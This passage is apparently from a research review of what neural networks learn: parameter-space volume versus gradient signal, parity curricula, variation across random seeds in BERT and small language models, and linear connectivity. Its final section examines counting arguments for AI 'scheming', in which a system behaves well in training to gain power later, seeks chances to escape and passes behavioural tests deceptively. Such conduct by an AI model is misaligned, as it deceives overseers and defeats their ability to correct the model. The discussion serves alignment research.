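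Their theory for very wide two-layer ReLU networks predicts that the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero before amplification. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to μ = 1.28, and 80% to μ = 0.84, so the 80% feature has more influence once its amplification is more than 1.52 times the other's. The rule depends on several approximations, including a simplified formula for the ReLU kernel.

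Linear networks showed little of this bias. With 3,200 examples and 100 inputs, a linear model has essentially one best solution, so learning one feature sooner doesn't change the final result. The bias appears in nonlinear networks, which can fit the data in many ways.

These experiments show that which features a network learns is predictable, but they don't isolate gradient signal as the cause. Amplifying a feature tenfold makes the gradient on its weights ten times as large. It also lets weights a tenth of the size produce the same output, and makes random networks depend more on the feature. Explanations based on gradient signal, weight size and volume therefore all predict that networks will favour the amplified feature. Similarly, if colour is easy to read from an untrained network, random networks that fit the labels would probably rely on colour too.

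Availability is also hard to separate from predictivity in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a feature's measured availability rises with its correlation with the label, and that the measure can miss a feature the network learns after another.

### Transformers and curricula

The architecture affects which features are available. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers with fully connected networks on data containing one or more parities, whose size and reliability could be set separately. The transformers coped better with noisy labels but had trouble learning large parities, even highly predictive ones. The fully connected networks did better on large parities as the amount of data grew. The comparison is limited because the transformers had about 35 times as many weights and used different training settings.

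With a fixed number of training steps, adding new examples sometimes slowed the transformers' training enough to lower their final accuracy. In one comparison, a transformer with twice the width, 30 times as many examples and twice as many steps did worse than the smaller setup. Paren found that training accuracy was also low in such cases, so these networks had not reached a solution. The volume hypothesis compares solutions that fit the data, so it doesn't apply to runs that fail to find one.

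A curriculum can provide the missing signal by teaching a network the steps towards a parity. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) uses the parity of the first relevant bit, then the first two, then the first three and so on as subtasks, so each subtask adds only one bit to the previous one. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a chain in which each answer is the parity of three bits, one of which is the previous answer. Revealing the previous answer leaves only two bits to find, which takes a number of examples roughly proportional to the sequence length.

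The training method determines whether a network learns the steps of a computation together or in order. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) proves that a simplified transformer can learn every step of computing a parity in one update if training uses reinforcement learning or supplies the correct earlier steps. If the network has to rely on its own earlier steps, it learns one step per update, and only if training filters out the noisy signal from later steps.

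*Learning through Internalization* (2026) uses a curriculum that starts with written-out intermediate steps and removes them one at a time. When the task was to compute the parity of nine bits out of 20, the transformer's attention gradually settled on the nine relevant bits, and by the end the network no longer needed the written steps. Such a curriculum doesn't change the final task, so it doesn't change the total volume of weights that solve it. If training succeeds with the curriculum but fails without it, volume can't explain the difference.

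The intermediate steps don't have to be readable. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), the network learned its own intermediate signals, which worked substantially better on parities than a curriculum that changed only the data. The paper's theory predicts that attention concentrates on the easiest predictive signal, which is the network's most recent intermediate result.

Networks that learn several parities at once can show the same dependence without a curriculum. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes a network trained on 32 tasks, some of which share parts. The loss on one task fell when the network learned the part specific to that task, stalled, and fell again only when the network learned the shared part. The average loss over many such tasks can look smooth even when each task improves suddenly.

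### Where volume and gradient signal differ

In some cases, random networks do predict what gradient descent can learn. In *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2022) define a target's initial alignment as the highest average squared correlation between the target and any unit in an untrained network. If the alignment shrinks faster than any inverse power of n, noisy gradient descent can't learn the target in a number of steps polynomial in n. The theorem covers fully connected networks and requires adding enough irrelevant bits to the input. Parities whose number of relevant bits grows with n can have an alignment this small, and random networks also almost never compute them.

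The two explanations make different predictions for parities with a fixed number of relevant bits. As n grows, the alignment shrinks only as a power of n, while the volume of networks close to the parity shrinks exponentially. Random sampling has to find a network that already computes the parity, but gradient descent can start from a network very slightly correlated with the parity and increase that correlation.

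The starting weights also affect the gradient signal. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) proves that SGD can learn parities of almost all the input bits when a two-layer network starts from random-sign weights. Gradient descent with limited precision and one particular loss can't learn them from Gaussian starting weights. This is only indirect evidence against volume as a predictor, because changing the distribution of starting weights also changes the volumes measured under it.

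A direct test would train a network on data that two rules fit equally well, with the rules chosen so that the explanations make opposite predictions about which one it learns. One rule could be the parity of five bits, and the other an arbitrary table of labels for eight other bits, with 37 irrelevant bits added to the input. The training set would contain only inputs on which the two rules agree.

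The parity has a short description and needs few hidden units, so it should have much more volume than the table, which takes about 256 bits to describe. But no single bit of the parity is correlated with the label, whereas each of the table's bits typically has a correlation of about 6%. By the leap formula, SGD would need about six million steps to find the parity. It would need about 50 to find the table, multiplied by a constant that could be large for such an irregular rule. Volume therefore favours the parity, while gradient signal probably favours the table. The two rules give different outputs on about half of all possible inputs, so testing the network on those inputs would show which rule it had learned.

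## Networks that differ only in random seed

Testing networks on inputs where two rules disagree can also show how often training produces each rule. Researchers train the same network on the same data many times, changing only the seed, and test every copy on these inputs. The share of copies that follow a rule is a direct estimate of that rule's optimiser probability, P_SGD, and does not depend on a theory of volume.

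The estimate becomes more precise with more runs. If 20 of 100 runs follow a rule, the true share is probably between about 13% and 29%. A rule that training produces 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 100 runs. These tests also sort networks only by their outputs, so networks that follow the same rule could still use different mechanisms to carry it out.

### One hundred copies of BERT

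McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights, which BERT had learned from a large amount of text. They differed only in the starting weights of the final classification layer and the order of the training examples.

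On ordinary test sentences, accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of examples on average. McCoy and colleagues then used a test set designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This assumption fails when the subject and object swap places, since "The dog chased the cat" doesn't imply "The cat chased the dog".

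| Sentences where word overlap misleads | Lowest accuracy | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five kinds together | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Extra phrase, such as "by the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Passive verb | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The size of the test set can't explain this spread. If errors on different sentences were independent, even a test of 100 sentences would produce a standard deviation of at most five percentage points. The observed standard deviation across copies was 17 points on sentences with swapped subjects and objects. Guessing would score 50%, so even the best copy had not reliably overcome the shortcut. The copies differed in how much they relied on word overlap, and didn't divide neatly into those that used it and those that didn't.

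McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss surface has many local minima that attract training equally, so which one a network reaches is essentially arbitrary. They did not measure the size of these minima.

### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on ordinary test data. They illustrate this with a model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β - 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how many days a person stays infectious. The early data therefore determine β - 1/D, but not β and D separately.

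For example, β = 0.2 with D = 10 and β = 0.6 with D = 2 both give growth of 10% a day. But in the model, infections peak at about 15% of the population in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D. Drawing the starting values from a different distribution changed the distribution of forecasts.

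Large image classifiers showed similar variation. Fifty copies of one network averaged 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated photographs they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The copies that did best on ordinary photographs were not noticeably better on pixelated ones. A larger network, pretrained on many more images, varied by 1.9 points on photographs with reduced contrast.

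The medical results were more mixed. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier also seemed to vary more on some skin types, but only one of the four types tested showed much evidence of more than sampling noise (p = 0.03). D'Amour and colleagues describe the skin results as exploratory.

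Most of these tests show that networks differ, but not which rules they follow. D'Amour and colleagues did measure a particular shortcut in one experiment. They pretrained a larger version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each pretrained network 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. All the fine-tuned networks did about equally well on the ordinary test, but the correlation between a network's gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

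### Variation that means very little

Differences between seeds on ordinary test data are often just noise. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 copies of an image classifier on CIFAR-10. The best and worst copies differed by 1.4 points on the test set. Jordan then split the test images in half. The quarter of networks that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second.

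If a network's errors on different images are independent, some networks will do well on a particular test set by luck. Under this assumption, test accuracy should have a standard deviation of 0.145 points across networks, and the observed value was 0.149. Mingard and colleagues had found similar near-independence on handwritten digits. Jordan estimates that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

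That figure was much higher when the test images differed from the training images, and Jordan doesn't know why. For networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the estimate was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches. Small differences in ordinary test scores are therefore a poor way to look for different strategies.

Jordan also repeated an earlier experiment in which changing a single bit of one starting weight produced as much variation between runs as changing the seed, although this depended on the length of training. If the choice of strategy is equally sensitive, basins of attraction lie very close together in the space of starting weights. Any practical theory could then predict only how often each strategy appears, not which one a particular run will learn.

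### Word order or sentence structure

The clearest cases involve training data that fit two known rules. English speakers turn a statement into a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary verb to the front, so "The dog will chase the cat that can swim" becomes "Will the dog chase the cat that can swim?" A network could learn a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary, or a hierarchical rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause, and both rules move "will" in this example.

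The hierarchical rule turns "The dog that can swim will bark" into "Will the dog that can swim bark?", while the linear rule turns it into "Can the dog that swim will bark?" Researchers leave questions on which the two rules differ out of training and use them as the test. A network that always follows the linear rule scores 0%, and one that always follows the hierarchical rule scores 100%.

*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reported a strong preference for the linear rule. Murty and colleagues (2023) later found that transformers could learn the hierarchical rule if training continued long after they had mastered the training task. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, traced part of the disagreement to what the networks had to predict. Networks trained to predict every word of both the statement and the question averaged about 75%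 over five seeds, and some reached 100%. When training scored only the question, no seed reached 100% with the standard settings, but three out of five did with one deeper network.

The rest of the training data also affects which rule a network learns. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained transformers with 50 seeds on questions that fit both rules, and in most experiments also on statements to copy unchanged. Every network answered the ordinary test questions perfectly. None of the 50 learned the hierarchical rule when there were no statements to copy, or only statements with an extra clause at the end. The networks strongly favoured that rule when all the statements had the extra clause in the middle, as in "The dog that can swim will bark".

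Copying a statement doesn't require either rule for forming questions, so both rules still fit all the training questions. Qin and colleagues argue that when a clause in the middle of a sentence separates the subject from its verb, a network can predict the sentence more efficiently if it represents the sentence's structure. The copied statements could therefore change the loss, volume and gradients of the two solutions at once.

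When the training data mixed the two kinds of statement, both rules appeared. Runs that stabilised scored close to either 0% or 100% on the test questions, depending on the seed. In other runs, accuracy on those questions kept swinging up and down while training loss and ordinary accuracy stayed steady. The outcome also depended on how many sentence structures the copied statements contained. With fewer than 5, networks memorised the structures. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

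The unstable runs make P_SGD depend on when training stops. The stable runs are evidence that training was not sampling freely from the posterior. If it had been, every long run would have moved between the two rules, spending time on each in proportion to that rule's posterior probability. Instead, some seeds stayed with one rule and some with the other, even after 300,000 steps.

### Both rules in one network

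A network may have learned a rule that isn't apparent from its answers. Ahuja and colleagues took a partly trained network that scored 30% on the test questions and removed some of its attention heads without changing the remaining weights. Removing one set of heads raised the score to 100%, while removing a different set instead lowered it to 0%.

The linear subnetwork appeared after about 6,000 training steps and the hierarchical one after about 9,000. Both persisted for most of the rest of training, even as the whole network's answers moved towards the hierarchical rule. The same procedure found neither rule in networks with random weights. It also found no linear subnetwork when the training data included 10,000 examples that only the hierarchical rule fits.

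This makes it harder to assign a volume to each mechanism. If most trained networks contain both, researchers can't sort them by which mechanism is present, and have to decide how strongly one must dominate the output for a network to count as using it.

### Predicting the rule from a comparison of grammars

Ahuja and colleagues also tried to predict which rule a network would learn. They used a simpler task, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the dog near the cats barks". The linear rule makes the verb agree with the nearest noun. They wrote a grammar for each rule, plus a grammar that lists every sentence pattern and another that allows words in any order, then calculated how probable each grammar was given the training data.

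The score is the natural logarithm of a prior plus the logarithm of the probability that the grammar gives to the data. The prior is higher for grammars with fewer rules.

| Grammar | Prior (120 patterns) | Fit (120 patterns) | Total (120 patterns) | Total (12 patterns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | -367 | -639 | -1,006 | -203 |
| Linear | -619 | -616 | -1,235 | -220 |
| List of patterns | -4,567 | -574 | -5,141 | -311 |
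| Any order | -58 | -2,297 | -2,355 | -172 |

With 120 sentence patterns, the hierarchical grammar is about 10^99 times as probable as the linear one, and transformers trained on these patterns followed the hierarchical rule almost perfectly. With 12 patterns, the grammar that allows any order has the highest score, and transformers showed no preference between the two rules. Varying the settings of the prior did not change the ranking of the main competing grammars.

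The second result is less convincing than the first. Even with 12 patterns, the hierarchical grammar is about 24 million times as probable as the linear one, yet the networks did not favour it. The calculation also counts each pattern once, although the networks trained on 50,000 sentences. Counting every sentence would multiply the fit scores for the larger dataset by about 400. The linear grammar, which fits slightly better, would then be more probable than the hierarchical one, and the list of patterns would be more probable than either.

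The prior is also over handwritten grammars, not network weights. Like Wurgaft and colleagues' model of in-context learning, the calculation weighs fit against a complexity measured outside the network. A short grammar may occupy little of a transformer's parameter space, just as sparse parity has a short description but a tiny volume. The method also selects a single grammar, so it can't explain why networks with different seeds learn different rules. Ahuja and colleagues present their result only as a correlation.

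### Straight paths between networks

Networks with different strategies can also occupy separate low-loss regions. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, studied the same 100 copies of BERT as McCoy and colleagues. For two networks with weights A and B, they measured the loss at points on the straight line between them,

αA + (1 - α)B

where α runs from 0 to 1. They first compared the five copies that did best on the misleading word-overlap sentences with the five that did worst. The line between two copies from the same group generally stayed at low loss on ordinary sentences. The line between copies from different groups usually crossed a barrier of higher loss.

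They then sorted all the copies into two clusters, using only the barriers between copies. A copy's position relative to the clusters predicted its accuracy on the misleading sentences much better than the sharpness of its minimum did. Networks trained to recognise duplicate questions showed a similar pattern. The clusters don't seem to come from reordered hidden units, because a method for matching units between networks found the units already aligned.

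*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes sorting the networks by strategy as essentially equivalent to sorting them by connectivity. Juneja and colleagues found a looser relationship, in which networks near the edge of one cluster behaved somewhat like those in the other, and the clusters accounted for only part of the variation in accuracy. The clusters also differed in ordinary accuracy, so the comparison is not strictly between solutions with equal loss.

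In the duplicate-question task, some shortcut-reliant networks near the boundary between clusters drifted towards the other cluster later in training. Networks near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre. The final strategy may therefore depend heavily on early training, when differences in gradient signal could matter most.

These results fit Scherlis and Belrose's version of the volume hypothesis, which concerns the choice between separate regions. But Juneja and colleagues did not measure the regions' volumes. When they call one basin "larger", they mean only that more of the trained networks ended up in it.

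### Language models trained from scratch

Repeating a language model's full training takes a lot of compute, so most studies use small models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds each. Accuracy on standard tests and the course of training were very consistent across seeds. The only clear outliers were two runs at the largest size, both with sudden spikes in the loss.

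The models agreed less about individual answers. Corrected for chance, agreement between seeds was about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On questions with four equally common answers, that would mean choosing the same answer about 62% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from guessing, since none of the models did better than chance on the hardest tests.

Other abilities do vary sharply between seeds. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to add and tested them on longer numbers than those in the training data. At many model sizes, the scores formed a high group and a low group, with few in between. Comparing one run at each size can therefore be misleading. If 30% of small models and 70% of larger ones succeed, a randomly chosen small model will fail and a randomly chosen larger one will succeed 49% of the time, although the success rate rises by only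 40 percentage points.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), language models of the same five sizes, also with ten seeds each, gained abilities suddenly and at unpredictable times, when they learned the attention patterns a task requires. A model that lacks an ability may therefore not have learned it yet, so such a model is a less useful test of the volume hypothesis.

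### The missing measurement of volume

None of these studies independently estimates the volume of each strategy. The frequencies provide only one side of the comparison, R(m), the share of runs that end with each mechanism, and only if each strategy corresponds to one mechanism. Variation between seeds is consistent with the volume hypothesis, which predicts a distribution of outcomes, but it doesn't support the hypothesis, because any theory in which the starting weights or the order of the data matter would also predict some variation.

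For fine-tuned networks, it is unclear which volume to measure. All 100 copies of BERT started from the same pretrained weights, apart from the small final layer. The distribution of starting weights therefore gives zero probability to any solution in which the pretrained weights have changed, as they did in every copy. Researchers would have to choose another distribution, such as a Gaussian centred on the pretrained weights, and the answer could depend on its width.

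The networks that Qin and colleagues trained would be easier to test, because all their weights start random and the mixture of training sentences changes how often the networks learn each rule. A volume estimate would have to predict these changes without using the training outcomes. It would also have to be extremely precise, since similar networks have about 18 million weights, and with that many dimensions even a tiny error in radius becomes a huge error in volume.

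## Volume arguments about the goals of AI systems

Some AI safety researchers have used similar reasoning, without measuring any volumes, to predict which goals an advanced AI system will learn. A system could behave well in training because its goal is to do the task, or because it has a different goal and predicts that behaving well will help it achieve that goal later. If both goals lead to the same behaviour in training, the training data can't determine which one the system learns.

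In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls the second case "scheming", meaning that a system performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power. Carlsmith estimates about a 25% chance of scheming in a somewhat better-than-human system trained with standard methods, if it pursues goals coherently and understands that it is in training.

### Counting goals

Carlsmith gives the example of a system that earns reward for collecting gold coins during an episode, the period over which training scores its behaviour. Four kinds of system could score highly:

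- One wants gold coins during the episode, as its developers intended.
- Another wants something that almost always goes with gold coins, such as gold objects, when every gold object in training is a coin.
- A third wants the reward itself.
- A schemer wants something beyond the episode, such as paperclips or staples, and collects coins in order to gain power later.

The first three need fairly specific goals, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal. According to the counting argument, there are "more" schemers that perform well, so training will probably produce one, other things being equal. Carlsmith warns that a simple count ignores the power of selection. Most arrangements of car parts aren't a car, but people still build cars. The argument therefore works only if training selects for good performance without selecting much between the goals that lead to it.

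Another version of the argument is that once a system understands how training works, SGD might improve its performance by changing its goal to the nearest one that earns full reward. Carlsmith compares this to finding the nearest restaurant to a house that has ten Mexican and a hundred Chinese restaurants within ten miles, where the Chinese restaurants represent scheming goals. If the locations are independent, there is a 91% chance that the nearest restaurant is Chinese. But Carlsmith notes that the argument is weaker if the Chinese restaurants are all in one neighbourhood. If they all shared one address, the probability would fall to about 9%. Scheming goals may be clustered because they all require the system to care about the distant future. This version depends on which goal training can reach most easily, so it concerns basins of attraction more than volume.

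### Two pictures of training

Hubinger makes both kinds of argument in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the transcript of a talk. Under high path dependence, similar training runs can produce very different systems, depending on what each learns first, while under low path dependence they all converge on essentially the same simple solution. Hubinger's evidence for high path dependence is the 100 copies of BERT that relied on word overlap to different degrees. The evidence for low path dependence includes grokking and Mingard and colleagues' comparison of SGD with Bayesian sampling. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

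The evidence for low path dependence is weaker than the talk suggests. Hubinger says the Bayesian comparison concerns the probability of a particular set of final weights, but it compared only the labels that networks gave, and systems with different motives could give the same labels. Similarly, networks that grok modular addition all get the sums right but use different sets of frequencies.

The talk compares three kinds of system that behave perfectly in training:

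| System | What training has to achieve | What its goal must specify | Extra reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | Perfect the system's goal before it understands training | The whole intended goal | None |
| Corrigibly aligned | Give it an exact pointer to the intended goal | The pointer | A little |
| Deceptively aligned | Extend its existing goals into the long term | Any long-term goal | Working out that it should cooperate for now |

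If path dependence is high, Hubinger expects the third to be the easiest to reach. Early in training, a system learns rough goals, such as moving to the right because the coin is always there. Perfecting these goals brings diminishing returns, so the system will probably understand the training process before its goals are perfected. A pointer can also be slightly wrong, as when a duckling follows the first thing it sees, which isn't its mother. Extending a rough goal into the future is a smaller change than perfecting the goal or correcting the pointer, and the system can then work out that cooperating is the best strategy.

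Carlsmith finds this worrying but uncertain. SGD changes a system in small steps, and a goal that extends only slightly further into the future may not improve performance. Earlier training has also shaped the system's habits around goals within the episode, so another goal of that kind may be closer than a scheming one.

If path dependence is low, the outcome depends on how simple and how fast each system is. Hubinger assumes that all three systems need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so only their goals differ in complexity. The schemer's goal can stay short even as the intended goal becomes more complicated. Carlsmith expects the difference in complexity to be small, because every system needs detailed concepts of things like honesty and human values, and the schemer avoids only the added complexity of making one of them its goal. Carlsmith also expects the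 disadvantage of the schemer's extra reasoning to outweigh the advantage of its simpler goal. Hubinger doubts that a preference for fast computation will prevent scheming, because in one experiment the smallest networks that fitted the training data made the worst predictions on new data.

In the talk, Hubinger does not estimate how much more probable scheming is. He says that a gap of 10 bits might be easy to overcome but a gap of 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different way of training. A 10-bit gap would make schemers about a thousand times as likely as non-schemers, and a 10,000-bit gap would make them about 10^3010 times as likely.

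### The overfitting objection

Belrose and Pope (2024) argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. In one of their examples, a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers to each. Almost all the functions that fit the 992 examples get nearly all the other sums wrong. A simple count therefore predicts that the network will fail on new sums, but such networks do generalise.

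Belrose and Pope criticize reliance on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how one divides the outcomes. If the outcomes are "schemes" and "doesn't scheme", the principle gives scheming a probability of 50%. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

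Carlsmith had told Belrose and Pope that a "hazy" version of the argument was more convincing. In this version, a system could become a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a reason to think training avoids it. In a reply under their post, Carlsmith points out that when people know little, they can reasonably spread their suspicions, such as by starting with a low probability for each of a town's 1,000 residents if one of them is a murderer. Carlsmith accepts that good evidence about SGD's biases could still make scheming unlikely.

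The objection refutes arguments that count functions as if they were equally probable, but not arguments from parameter-space volume, because random weights are more likely to produce simple functions.

Belrose and Pope also question whether there is a definite set of goals to count. An AI system may have no separate component that stores its goal, only many habits that people summarise as a goal. The number of possible goals, like the volume of a mechanism, would then depend on the level of description.

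They also offer evidence that SGD tends to find functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. A schemer must change its behaviour abruptly when it notices a chance to escape, which is a reason to expect schemers to have less volume, although the strength of the bias depends on the architecture. Large networks can also retain abrupt changes of behaviour. Hubinger cites an experiment in which deceptive behaviour persisted through safety training in large models but not small ones. Turner replies that the researchers had deliberately trained the behaviour into those models, so the result is little evidence of whether it would arise by itself.

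One commenter describes a more direct test of which goal a system learns. Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand edge, and it learned to go right. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of episodes was enough to make the agent seek the coin, even though a vast number of strange rules would also have fitted those episodes. Another commenter replied that such agents are far too simple to scheme, and that a capable schemer with any goal would seek the coin during training, so moving the coin would not remove the schemer.

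The argument is still in use. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes its general form as inferring that X is more likely than Y because there are many more Xs than Ys, unless there is a strong reason to expect Y. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares it to creationist arguments that functioning proteins are too rare among possible proteins to have arisen by chance. Evolution doesn't pick proteins at random, which raises the question of whether training selects at random.

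### Counting programs

In a reply to Belrose and Pope, Hubinger agrees that counting functions is a mistake and proposes counting programs instead. In Buzaglo and colleagues' example, a computer reads random bits, so a program of n bits has probability 2^-n.

Suppose a program that captures the pattern in the training data takes 20 bits, while one that memorises the data takes 40 bits, plus another 100 to specify its outputs on new inputs. There are 2^100 memorising programs, each with probability 2^-140, so their combined probability is 2^-40. The program that captures the pattern has probability 2^-20, which is about a million times as high, so this kind of counting correctly predicts generalisation.

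Hubinger then applies the method to goals. Suppose the intended goal takes 30 bits to specify and a particular scheming goal takes 35, with 20 to specify that the system has some long-term goal and 15 to specify which one. The intended goal is simpler than any single scheming goal. But the last 15 bits can take any values, so scheming goals have a combined probability of 2^-20, 1,024 times that of the intended goal.

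The result depends on the assumption that "some long-term goal" takes fewer bits to specify than the intended goal. Hubinger thinks this is probably true but accepts that others could dispute it. Belrose sees no reason to expect conclusions about this imaginary computer to apply to neural networks. Turner adds that writing the argument in symbols only restates intuitions and can give them unearned credibility. Hubinger answers that the formal version prevents counting errors, though it can't show that the assumptions are true.

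Program length is also a poor substitute for volume, as the tiny volume of sparse parity shows.

### From programs to weights

Turner argues in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) that a repaired argument would have to estimate how much parameter-space volume leads to scheming. This estimate would count every way a network can implement each function, including those that differ only by a symmetry of the architecture. The criticism covers language models that receive only light further training after learning to predict text, and Turner agrees that deliberately training systems to pursue goals could be dangerous.

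Hubinger says that the arguments were always about parameter settings. Turner doubts this because Hubinger counted essentially one internally aligned system in a talk, even though reordering a network's hidden units alone gives an enormous number of equivalent settings. They agree that researchers don't understand parameter space well enough to count them reliably.

The case for expecting schemers is stronger when stated in terms of free directions. Hubinger argues that a system cooperating to survive training performs equally well whether it wants coins, stamps or paperclips. The weights that specify its goal could then vary without affecting the loss, which would lower its learning coefficient.

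The rest of the system may cancel this advantage. Suppose the intended goal constrains 1,000 directions in parameter space and a scheming goal constrains only 200. If the reasoning needed for scheming constrains another 500, the schemer has 300 fewer constraints in total, and its learning coefficient is 150 lower. If that reasoning instead constrains another 900, the schemer has 100 more constraints, and its coefficient is 50 higher. Supporters of the counting argument can reply that a powerful system needs most of this reasoning whatever its goal, as Hubinger assumes.

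The same freedom creates a problem for the schemer, because a goal that training doesn't hold in place may drift. Carlsmith credits this objection to Katja Grace and thinks it could be a serious problem for systems that scheme to protect their goals. A system that expects its goal to drift has less reason to cooperate for the sake of that goal.

### Do schemers have equal loss?

Comparing volumes alone makes sense only if the systems perform equally well. Hubinger assumes they do by considering training so varied and difficult that only a system that fully understands the intended goal can succeed. Carlsmith gives two reasons why they might not. First, a schemer uses some of its computation to plan and look for chances to escape, which could reduce its performance. Second, before a system understands that it is in training, it has no reason to hide a long-term goal, so training penalises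 the goal whenever pursuing it reduces reward.

Even a small difference in loss could outweigh a large difference in volume. As a rough illustration, suppose that scheming raises the average loss by 0.001. By the free-energy formula, after a million training examples a schemer would need a learning coefficient about 72 lower than a non-schemer's to be equally probable. After ten million examples, the coefficient would need to be about 620 lower.

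The difference could also favour schemers. Hubinger argues that a schemer uses everything it knows about the training process to perform well, whereas a system with a slightly wrong pointer keeps following that pointer even after learning what its developers want. In that case, the schemer would have a lower loss until training corrected the pointer.

### Can singular learning theory supply the volumes?

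Jesse Hoogland, who works on singular learning theory, commented on Turner's post that the theory already makes predictions about volume, and pointed to a forthcoming post by Daniel Murfet. After reading it, Turner replied that it didn't seem to answer the question for deep learning specifically. Hoogland agreed, explaining that the theory shows how to measure a basin's volume through the learning coefficient, and that Murfet's post relates the coefficient to inductive biases in one setting. Hoogland expected useful predictions about deep learning to come later.

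In the AXRP podcast episode *38.2* (2024), Hoogland hoped that singular learning theory, once better developed, would someday help detect a model planning to turn against its developers. A later talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025), describes the theory as an attempt to predict how AI systems generalise by relating their training data to their internal structure.

Current methods would be difficult to apply to scheming. The learning coefficient describes the region around an existing network, so researchers would need a schemer and a non-schemer with the same training loss, and a reliable way to tell them apart. Behavioural tests may not be enough, because a schemer would try to pass them.

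A measurement around one network might also miss most of the relevant volume. In the analysis of modular addition described in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning, but not the thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, no single basin controls the free energy. The answer may also differ between architectures. In a discussion with Hoogland, Joar Skalse suggests that differences in the parameter-function map, such as those between transformers and older text-processing architectures, could greatly change the probability that a network learns to pursue goals at all.
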